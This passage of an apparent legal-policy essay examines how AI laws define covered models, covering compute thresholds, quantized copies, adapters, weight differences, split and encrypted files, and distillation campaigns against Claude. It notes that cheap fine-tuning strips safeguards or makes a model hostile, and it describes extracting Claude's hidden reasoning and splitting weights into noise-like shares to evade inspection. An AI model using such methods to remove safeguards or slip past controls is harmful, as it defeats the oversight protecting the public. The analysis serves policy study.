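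SB 1047 would have closed part of the gap by requiring developers to have protections against unauthorised access in place before training a covered model. In practice, those protections would also have applied to checkpoints, including early ones that did not meet the definition of a covered model.

The Commission's approach is broader. It treats the stages of development as one model and expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission, possibly long before any checkpoint reaches that amount. The example checkpoint is already well past 10^25. If a checkpoint were still below that amount, the Commission would know about the project, but the heavier duties would apply only once the model met the conditions for systemic risk. A developer could argue that a checkpoint at 0.8 × 10^25 has not met them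 yet.

A statute could cover every checkpoint from a training run that the developer planned to take past the compute threshold, including those saved before the run reached it. Taken literally, this would include files saved in the first hour, which are almost useless. Adding a minimum, such as a tenth of the threshold, would exclude those files, but people could then avoid the law by using checkpoints saved just below that minimum.

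### Small changes and long answers

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a change in a model is roughly proportional to the computation used to make it, which is often wrong for fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code.

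If each example were 500 tokens long and the base model above had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same training on that model would take about 4 × 10^19 operations. That is one five-millionth of the original training compute and would cost about $45 at the earlier price. Fine-tuning can also remove many of a model's safeguards at a similarly low cost. All of these changes use far less than one third of the original compute and far less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

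The Commission's main test could still cover a small but dangerous change, because it depends on the effect on capabilities and risk and uses compute only as an indication. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, describes the assessment as case by case. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who made such a change could rely on that statement, although neither the test nor the FAQ is binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

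One argument for not regulating people who make small modifications is that they are numerous and mostly harmless, and a developer that publishes weights can predict that people will remove the safeguards. The Commission justified the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. That reasoning holds only if the original provider assesses the risks of smaller ones. SB 1047 explicitly required developers to test for the risks of later modification, whereas SB 53 leaves this to the developer's own framework.

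Computation at the time of use is a separate problem, because the same file can perform at quite different levels depending on how much computation its operator uses. A language model needs about two operations per weight for every token it writes, so writing a hundred times more text to answer a question takes about a hundred times more computation. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that longer reasoning can improve answers considerably. Users can also run many attempts and keep the best one.

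California's definitions and the EU guidelines do not count the computation a model uses to answer users. The Commission does count the computation when a developer uses a model to generate unpublished training data. Including users' computation in the definition of a model would make little sense, because the total would differ from one user to the next and keep rising after release. A law aimed at such use has to regulate chips or data centres instead.

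Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is otherwise favourable to SB 53, observes that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 5 × 10^25 after 16 months and 1.25 × 10^25 after four years. The statute would then miss new models that are stronger than older ones it still covers.

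### Alternatives to counting operations

The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. *Legal Considerations* notes that developers can estimate compute before training starts and that outsiders can verify it more easily than most other measures. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can drift from its purpose. Each of the main alternatives fixes part of this problem but creates new ones.

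A capability test classifies a model by what it can do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, covered models that performed well at tasks posing serious security risks or "could be easily modified" to do so, so a developer could not avoid coverage by adding safeguards that were easy to remove. An earlier version of SB 1047 similarly covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The sponsors replaced that clause with the $100 million condition after critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation.

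The main drawback of capability tests is uncertainty. A developer may not know whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model, and a regulator has to trust the tests. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the EU's AI Office said in its 2025 draft guidelines that benchmarks were "too immature" to provide reliable criteria. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

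In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold for modified models but adding a structured check for whether the change introduces or increases a risk. They also want the base developer to keep an unmodified copy, so that investigators can run the same test on both versions and see whether a fault came from the original or from the modification. Their risk check would suit the $45 example much better than the one-third rule does. It would also require every serious modifier to do some risk analysis, including the many whose changes turn out to be harmless.

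A lineage rule covers anything made from a regulated model, however small the change. SB 1047's list of derivatives was a partial lineage rule, and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would extend to fine-tuned copies. Such a rule is hard to avoid by adjusting an operation count, but it does not settle who should be responsible. Under one proposal, Ball's (2025) draft bill *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, whoever fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned model.

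That would make all three modifiers developers, but Ball's draft requires a company to publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months. Ball argues that transparency rules for the largest developers do not burden startups. The draft also avoids most disputes about checkpoints and versions, because the duties apply to the company, and accountants can check its spending.

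A rule based on company size can miss a small company that fine-tunes a large company's published weights. Even the $90 million modification would not by itself make a company subject to Ball's threshold. SB 53's revenue test can similarly miss a well-funded laboratory that sells little. Both rules identify organisations that can afford compliance more reliably than they identify dangerous files.

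California will have to consider these choices in its annual review of SB 53's definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria if one company does all the training. If several developers have trained a model in turn, even the latest may not know the total compute used.

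## Quantized files, adapters and other partial copies

Each modifier in the last section's example started with a complete copy of the base model. A person can also receive a model without receiving the original file. They may get a compressed copy in which every number is different, a small file of changes to a model they already have, or several pieces that don't work until someone joins them. Training compute doesn't help much in classifying these transfers, because compressing, splitting or merging files takes little or no training.

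### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value in a small set. For one of its 4-bit formats, llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks of 32, chooses one scale factor for each block, and stores every weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*).

If four of the weights in a block are 0.42, −0.13, 0.07 and −0.71, and the scale factor is 0.1, the program stores 4, −1, 1 and −7. When someone runs the model, the software multiplies these by the scale factor and gets 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.7. All four numbers have changed, but none by more than 0.03. The errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products. With 4 bits for each of its 32 weights and 16 bits for the scale factor, the block takes 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

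Several research groups have measured how much of a model's ability survives quantization. Kurt tested a Llama model on five general benchmarks. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, ran six reasoning tests on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using several quantization methods. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

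| Bits per weight | Model and test | Original's score | Compressed copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 3.1 8B, general tests | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| 4 | Qwen3-30B, reasoning tests | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 |
| 4 | Qwen3-4B, reasoning tests | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 |
| 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, general tests | 69.5 | 65.5 to 68.8 |
| 3 | Qwen3-4B, reasoning tests | 72.5 | 45.7 to 67.1 |
| About 2 | A 14-billion-weight model, MATH-500 | 97.5 | 94.8 |

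An 8-bit copy is nearly as good as the original. *Towards Green AI* (2026) likewise found most 8-bit copies within 2.5 percent of full-precision accuracy, with more variation at 4 bits. In tests by Lian and colleagues, some copies scored higher than their originals, but probably by chance, because each test had at most 100 questions. Lian and colleagues also found that compressed models tend to reason at greater length. The 3-bit Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much as the original on average with two of the methods, which cancels some of the savings from a smaller file.

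At 2 bits per weight, a copy's performance depends more on the compression method than on size. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 4.8 percent on MATH-500 when compressed by a standard method without retraining, and 78.3 percent when the compressed model was retrained. Sukthanker and Cameron also use retraining. They train the compressed model to imitate the original, adjusting first the scale factors and then, if it helps, the rounded numbers. Their 14-billion-weight copy takes up 3.74 GB, compared with 29.5 GB for the original.

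A law that exempted heavily compressed copies as harmless would therefore exempt some very good ones. It would also need a better measure of compression than the advertised number of bits. Sukthanker and Cameron note that some "2-bit" releases of Qwen3-14B actually use between 2.4 and 3.1 bits per weight.

Retraining also makes a quantized copy harder to classify legally. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a copy made by rounding alone would have counted as a derivative, but a cheaply retrained 2-bit copy would have fallen outside the definition because its retraining did not meet the $10 million condition.

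The former US export entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, defined parameters as values "learned during training", so an exporter could have argued that the 4 and the −7 in the example were not parameters because they came from rounding. A court would probably have rejected this, since the rounded numbers are useful only because they approximate the learned ones. The argument does not arise under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders because the bill names quantization.

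### The leaked Mistral model

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight language model called miqu on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan. The files were all quantized, the largest to about five bits per weight. The model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, on most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

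Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that the site remove the files.

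Nobody has reported a leak of Mistral's original 16-bit weights, but other people built new models without them. One user multiplied out the scale factors to produce a 16-bit version, which restored the file's size but not the lost precision. Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* page describes a fine-tuned version of that expanded copy. According to Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* page, another user interleaved the expanded copy's layers with themselves to make a 103-billion-weight model with 120 layers. The Llama 2 model that Mistral started from has 80 layers.

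To cover this whole family, a law on derivatives would have had to include models much larger than the original.

### Adapters

The most common kind of adapter is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. A low-rank adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

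W' = W + BA

If W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it holds about 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.39 percent as many as W. Their product is the same size as W, and the software can add it to W as the model runs. The software can also add the product permanently and save the result, W', in which case the adapter no longer exists as a separate file.

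Adapters can be much smaller than this. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes one that gets a 32-billion-weight model to reason step by step, with less than 0.03 percent as many weights as the model itself. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained an adapter of 13 numbers, which takes up 26 bytes. Using it, a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights scored 91 percent on a test of school maths problems.

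Someone could read those 13 numbers over the telephone. They contain hardly any mathematical knowledge, and they work because the base model could already nearly solve the problems. Morris and colleagues got this result only with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Training on worked examples needed 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers to reach the same performance. Still, no minimum file size could separate adapters that matter from those that do not.

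People already share adapters separately from their base models. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) mentions growing collections on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for image models. Sending an adapter to someone who has the base model has the same effect as sending the whole fine-tuned model, but the adapter is useless to anyone without the base model.

Whether someone who posts an adapter has supplied a model depends on the wording of the law. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, which an adapter can't do on its own. A regulator could treat the adapter and its base model together as a modified model, but the person who posted the adapter supplied only part of it.

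ECCN 4E091 was potentially much broader because it controlled "parameters" without setting a minimum number. The values in a secret adapter for a controlled model are learned during training and form part of the adapted model, so on a literal reading, exporting even 13 of them would have required a licence. That would have been sensible if the recipient had stolen the base model and needed only the adapter to make it useful, but strange if they had no access to the base model.

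### Weight differences and licences

In spring 2023, researchers at several American universities fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and called the result Vicuna. LLaMA's licence didn't let them give Meta's weights to everyone, so they published the differences between the two models' weights. If a weight was 0.42 in LLaMA and 0.45 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. A user who had LLaMA could run one command to add these differences to its weights and get Vicuna.

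The file released for Vicuna was as large as the model, unlike an adapter, because it had one number for every weight. It was useless without LLaMA, so in principle Meta still decided who could use Vicuna, but LLaMA had leaked a month earlier and anyone could download both files.

Someone who has Vicuna and the difference file can also recover LLaMA by subtracting the difference from Vicuna. Every number in the file depends on one of Meta's weights, so Meta could have argued that the file was derived from its model. The researchers could have replied that it contained only their own changes.

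The maker of Senku relied on the same distinction between the changes and the base model. On the Hugging Face page, the maker gives up all copyright in "my diffs" but acknowledges that the downloadable model is a merge with the leaked one. A fine-tuner can give up rights in the changes, but that does not legalise the base model.

Model licences now often define derivatives, but their definitions differ. Stability AI, which makes image models, lists low-rank adapters by name in its community licence. Google's terms for Gemma 3 cover modifications, works based on Gemma, and models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like it. Meta's Llama 4 licence covers the model "and any portion thereof", but leaves "derivative works" undefined. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a general software licence whose definition of derivative works excludes anything that remains "separable" from the original.

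| Licence | Is an adapter a derivative? | A model trained on the outputs? | The outputs themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI Community License | Yes, by name | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 terms | Probably, as a work based on Gemma | Yes, if its maker wants it to perform like Gemma | No |
| Llama 4 licence | Probably, under ordinary copyright ideas | Not by name, but if its maker distributes it, its name must begin with "Llama" | Not by name |
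| Apache 2.0 | Arguably not while it stays in its own file | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Apache 2.0's definition of derivative works was written for programs that link to one another, but it also fits adapters well. Under that definition, the same changes might be a separate work in an adapter file but part of a derivative once someone merges them into the weights. This matters little for Qwen3, because Apache 2.0 lets people share derivatives freely. In a criminal statute, the same wording would let suppliers escape liability by keeping adapters in separate files.

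Licences can use broad definitions because users accept them in exchange for the model. Someone who finds a leaked copy on a message board has not agreed to the licence, so the developer must rely on copyright or another general law.

### Split and merged files

Large models usually come in several files, such as the four that hold the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. If four people each post one file, none of them has posted a working model. A law covering "the weights" might not apply to any of them, while a law covering "any part of the weights" would apply to all four but also to a researcher who published a single layer to illustrate a paper. UK copyright law uses a standard in between, under which copying "any substantial part" of a work can be an infringement. A quarter of a model's weights would probably count as substantial, but a rule with a fixed percentage would encourage people to split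 the model into smaller pieces.

A more careful person can split a model into two files that each look like random noise. They generate a random number for each weight, subtract it from the weight using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and post the results on one site and the random numbers on another. Adding the two files together restores every weight exactly, but an inspector who found only one of them could not show that it had anything to do with a model.

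A merged model, by contrast, has the regulated weights all in one place but mixed with others. Some merges stack layers from different parents, and an investigator may be able to pick out the layers that came from a restricted model. Others average the parents' weights. If the average is 99 percent one parent and 1 percent a restricted model, every weight derives partly from the restricted model, though the merged model may have gained no ability from it. The FRONTIER Act lists merging among the changes after which an emergency order still covers a model, but it sets no minimum share for the restricted model.

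Export law's test for incorporated components works for a chip in a machine but is hard to apply to a merged model. When BIS calculates how much American content a foreign product contains, it counts a controlled item as incorporated if it is "essential to the functioning of the foreign equipment", customarily included in sales, and re-exported with the product. In a model made by stacking layers from other models, almost every layer is essential, because removing one usually makes the model work badly. In a model made by averaging weights, nobody can remove the American part to test whether it is essential.

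### Encrypted copies and their keys

An encrypted weight file contains the whole model, but nobody can use it without the key. The BIS regulations do not count sending such a file abroad as an export if it meets the conditions in section 734.18 of the EAR. The contents must be unclassified. The sender must encrypt them to a recognised standard "end to end", so that they stay encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient and no third party gets the means to decrypt them. Nobody may intentionally store the file in a Group D:5 country, such as China. The sender and the recipient may be the same person. The arms export rules on eCFR contain a parallel exemption.

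A Californian developer can therefore back up encrypted weights on a rented server in Dublin without exporting them, as long as the key stays in the United States. If the cloud company's staff open the encrypted file, that is not a release under section 734.18. The exemption would not cover running the model in Dublin, because it applies only to sending, taking or storing the weights in encrypted form, and someone would have to decrypt them in Ireland for the chips to use them.

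Under section 734.19 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), anyone who would need permission to transfer technology or software needs comparable permission to transfer "access information" for it, such as a decryption key, if they know that this would lead to an unauthorised release. The EAR therefore treat sending a key to a foreign competitor that already holds the encrypted model file as in effect sending the model, even though a typical key is only 32 bytes long.

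Another paragraph of the same section gives software licence keys the same classification as the programs they unlock. That paragraph fits weights poorly because it covers software, and BIS classified weights as technology. The rule on access information expressly covers both software and technology, but prosecutors would have to prove what the sender knew.

English law gives a similar result, because possession under *Porter* depends on whether the person can retrieve the file. A thief who has an encrypted file but no key would probably not possess the model until they got the key. A developer would still want to treat the theft as serious, because the thief might buy the key from someone else years later.

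### Kits, frames and conversion parts

American gun law has covered incomplete weapons since the Gun Control Act of 1968, which defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and also the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule applying this definition to kits and unfinished frames, which companies had been selling without serial numbers or background checks.

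In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a federal rule that treats some gun kits and unfinished frames as firearms. It rejected a claim that the Gun Control Act could never cover such things. The Court considered a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", from which a person who had never seen one before made a working pistol in 21 minutes. It reasoned that the kit counted as a weapon because the Act counts a starter gun as one, although converting a starter gun can take most of an hour. The same company's unfinished frame needed only a few minutes' work to remove plastic tabs and drill holes.

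Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Court that people often name manufactured things before they are finished, as when someone calls an IKEA purchase a table while it is still in its box. He compared the question of how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the Act to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap, and left it to later cases. The ATF accepted that a trigger or barrel sold separately is not a firearm.

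The frame rule works fairly well for separating a model's weights from everything else. Congress chose the one part that a gun cannot do without and regulated it as if it were the gun. A statute could treat the base weights the same way and leave tokenizers, configuration files and most adapters unregulated, like triggers and barrels. The comparison fails within the weights, because no single layer plays the role of a frame. A serial number stamped on a frame also stays there unless someone files it off, whereas a copied file can lose its labels in seconds.

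"Readily converted" is a less useful test. Rebuilding Vicuna from a difference file takes minutes for someone who has LLaMA, and decrypting a model takes minutes for someone who has the key. Because the work is easy, the answer depends on whether the person can get the missing piece. The ATF considers whether other necessary parts are available, but the availability of digital files can change overnight. On that test, the Vicuna difference file became readily convertible when LLaMA leaked, and a person storing an encrypted model would possess a usable one as soon as someone published the key. The test is also too broad. If conversion included fine-tuning, almost any open-weight model could count as a dangerous one, since removing safeguards is inexpensive.

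In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held that the ATF's rule violated both the Second Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of due process, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). The Supreme Court had decided only whether the Act authorised the rule. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) explains that the ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise and expense, to decide whether someone can "readily" finish a part. O'Connor found that this left people to guess when a piece of plastic becomes a firearm. His order protects one company and the members of a gun-rights group, and the ATF says it is still reviewing its frame rule. The Second Amendment does not apply to model weights, but the vagueness objection would also apply to an eight-factor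 test for model files.

The federal definition of a machine gun is more precise. As quoted in AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026), it covers any part designed "solely and exclusively" to convert a weapon into a machine gun. It also covers a combination of parts that someone could assemble into one, if a single person possesses or controls them all.

The clause on combinations suits split files, weight differences and encrypted copies. Someone who has all the pieces of a model, or a file and its key, would possess the model. Someone with only one piece would not, so they wouldn't become an offender just because a stranger published the missing piece, at least until they downloaded it. A group could still evade the clause if each member kept one piece and they joined the pieces only when needed, so prosecutors would have to show that the group controlled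 the pieces together.

The clause on conversion parts suits adapters because most are made for one base model, as a conversion part is made for one kind of gun. A law could cover adapters designed only to remove a restricted model's safeguards without covering the thousands that change a chatbot's tone. But the "solely and exclusively" requirement, which a metal part can easily meet, is easy to avoid with software. Someone could also train the same adapter to write better poetry, which would give it a second purpose.

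## Distilled models

Developers train a distilled model on another model's answers, so it doesn't contain that model's weights or need them to run. The quantized copies, adapters and merged files in the last section all contain some of the original weights or need them to work.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the existing model the teacher and the new one the student. The developer collects prompts, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests from its own customers. It sends them to the teacher, records the answers, and trains the student to produce the same answers.

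A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them. At each position in the answer, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

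Suppose the prompt asks for a drug's main side effect, and the teacher gives "nausea" a probability of 50 percent, "headache" 30 percent and "dizziness" 20 percent. A student trained on these probabilities can learn about all three answers from one example. But customers of a hosted model usually see only the word it picked. If that word was "nausea", the loss reduces to −log q("nausea"), the same loss developers use to train on any other text. The developer then needs many more answers to learn as much about the teacher, but can use any model that answers questions as the teacher, even one that splits text into different tokens.

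Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the result. Some developers also have the teacher grade answers, and a student can be trained on those grades without imitating the teacher's text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, having Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a marking scheme.

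A distilled model need not share any weights with its teacher, so a law about copies of weights does not cover it. Neither does a law about derivatives if it requires some copying of the file. Anthropic notes that distillation is also routine among leading developers, who use it on their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

### The allegations

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no figures. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek staff had accessed its models through disguised third-party routes. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a longer report published in September, accused seven Chinese companies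 and counted exchanges for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
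| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that create accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. Anthropic says it linked the traffic to particular companies through internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests. Alibaba's requests contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors.

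The US government made similar accusations in a September 2026 joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are hard to accept as written. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025, months after R1 and V3 first came out, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

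In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had reduced the amount of data harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. According to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to tokens of Claude's reasoning.

### How much the students gained

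DeepSeek answered the accusation about OpenAI in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It said the underlying model, V3, had learned from web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly and unintentionally. DeepSeek gave this reply before Anthropic made its accusations, so it does not address them.

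There is good evidence that distillation works. DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of improving a base model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47 percent on a mathematics competition, while training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6 percent. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

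It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of any particular Chinese model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the examples in DeepSeek's own experiment. The later totals are far larger, but not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter chip controls, so it benefits from a high estimate. Its evidence about who sent the requests is more convincing than its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on them.

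### Contract, hacking and trade secrets

Anthropic says that the campaigns broke its terms of service, which is probably true of any company that opened accounts to train a rival model. A breach gives Anthropic a reason to close the accounts, but suing is harder. SenseTime, which bought its transcripts, may never have agreed to the terms. A distiller could also argue that copyright law overrides a contractual ban on copying text that the provider doesn't own. A federal judge in California accepted a similar argument in 2024, when the social network X sued a company for collecting its users' posts. Even if Anthropic won, it might struggle to collect damages in China, though it might have less trouble collecting from Alibaba, which does business in the United States.

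The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who pays for a model's answers and trains another model on them has probably broken a contract but not this statute.

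The case is much stronger against someone who uses stolen keys, since the thief was never allowed in, or who returns after a ban. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a company broke the statute by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by saving the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the reference back into text. Whether this breaks the statute is a harder question. A court might see it as entering a closed part of the system, or only as asking a question that the provider would prefer its model not to answer.

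Federal trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring such information by improper means, including misrepresentation, but expressly allows reverse engineering. An answer that Anthropic sells to any customer is unlikely to count as a secret. The hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate because Anthropic encrypts or summarises it. A large enough collection of ordinary answers might also qualify. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had copied millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote. Trade secret law could also help the teacher's developer because a court can forbid further use of the secret, which might include use of the student.

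Copyright gives AI companies less protection against distillation, because a chatbot's answers, like weights, usually lack the human author that American law requires. Anthropic's commercial terms also give customers any rights that exist in those answers. AI companies are in a weak position to argue that training on other people's text infringes copyright. In 2025, Anthropic persuaded a federal judge that training on books it had lawfully bought was fair use.

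### Sanctions

A user who receives a model's answers does not receive the model, which is a problem for export controls, as it was in the dispute over Fable. Anthropic argues that chip controls still help, because large-scale distillation requires many advanced chips.

The Commerce Department could instead put a company on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American goods, software or technology. Officials would need specific facts suggesting that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests, but not proof that one model descends from another. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) cites a Reuters report from June that the department planned to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

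Listing a company would make it harder for it to buy chips. It would not by itself stop the company from using Claude, if remote use is a service rather than an export. Nor would it affect student models that are already public, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it.

Uren doubts that anything short of a general ban would stop the supply of transcripts. Chinese professors, programmers and hobbyists pay for disguised access to American models, often at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell the conversation logs to AI companies, and closing one company's accounts does not stop this trade.

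### Statutes and bills that name distillation

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI statute that the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered distilled models. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the Act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, "to train a smaller model with similar capabilities". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the threshold at $5 million spent on distillation. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the 10^26 that otherwise made a model a frontier model.

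This definition would have been hard to apply to a rival's model. Developers often keep the number of weights secret, so an outsider could not tell whether the student was smaller than the teacher. A student of the same size would not have been covered. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The clause would have been easiest to enforce against large American companies that distil their own models.

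New York's legislature removed distilled models from the RAISE Act's definition of a frontier model in amendments completed in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as following California's, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that it leaves distilled models out. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will cover a distilled model only if that model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

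Two federal bills deal with distillation directly. One is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges Congress to pass it and to add the accused laboratories to the Entity List. The other, a bipartisan bill from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for companies on defending against foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Neither had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also apply to models trained in substantial part on a restricted model's outputs, but would not bind a foreign laboratory acting alone.

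### Distillation or mere exposure

Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as one over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Any law that names distilled models has similar trouble drawing a line, because the web now contains so much text written by AI. If DeepSeek's account of V3 is right, a developer can train on a rival's answers without prompting the rival's model.

A fixed share of the training data would be a poor test. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges gave it 2,000 tokens of usable text, and it trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the exchanges would supply 302 billion tokens, or about 2 percent. That is well below the ten percent at which a teacher's computation began to count under the former US export rule. But someone who fine-tunes a small model on 1,000 chatbot answers takes all of the new training data from one teacher. Similar performance is also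 an unreliable test, since developers who use much the same public data and methods often get similar models.

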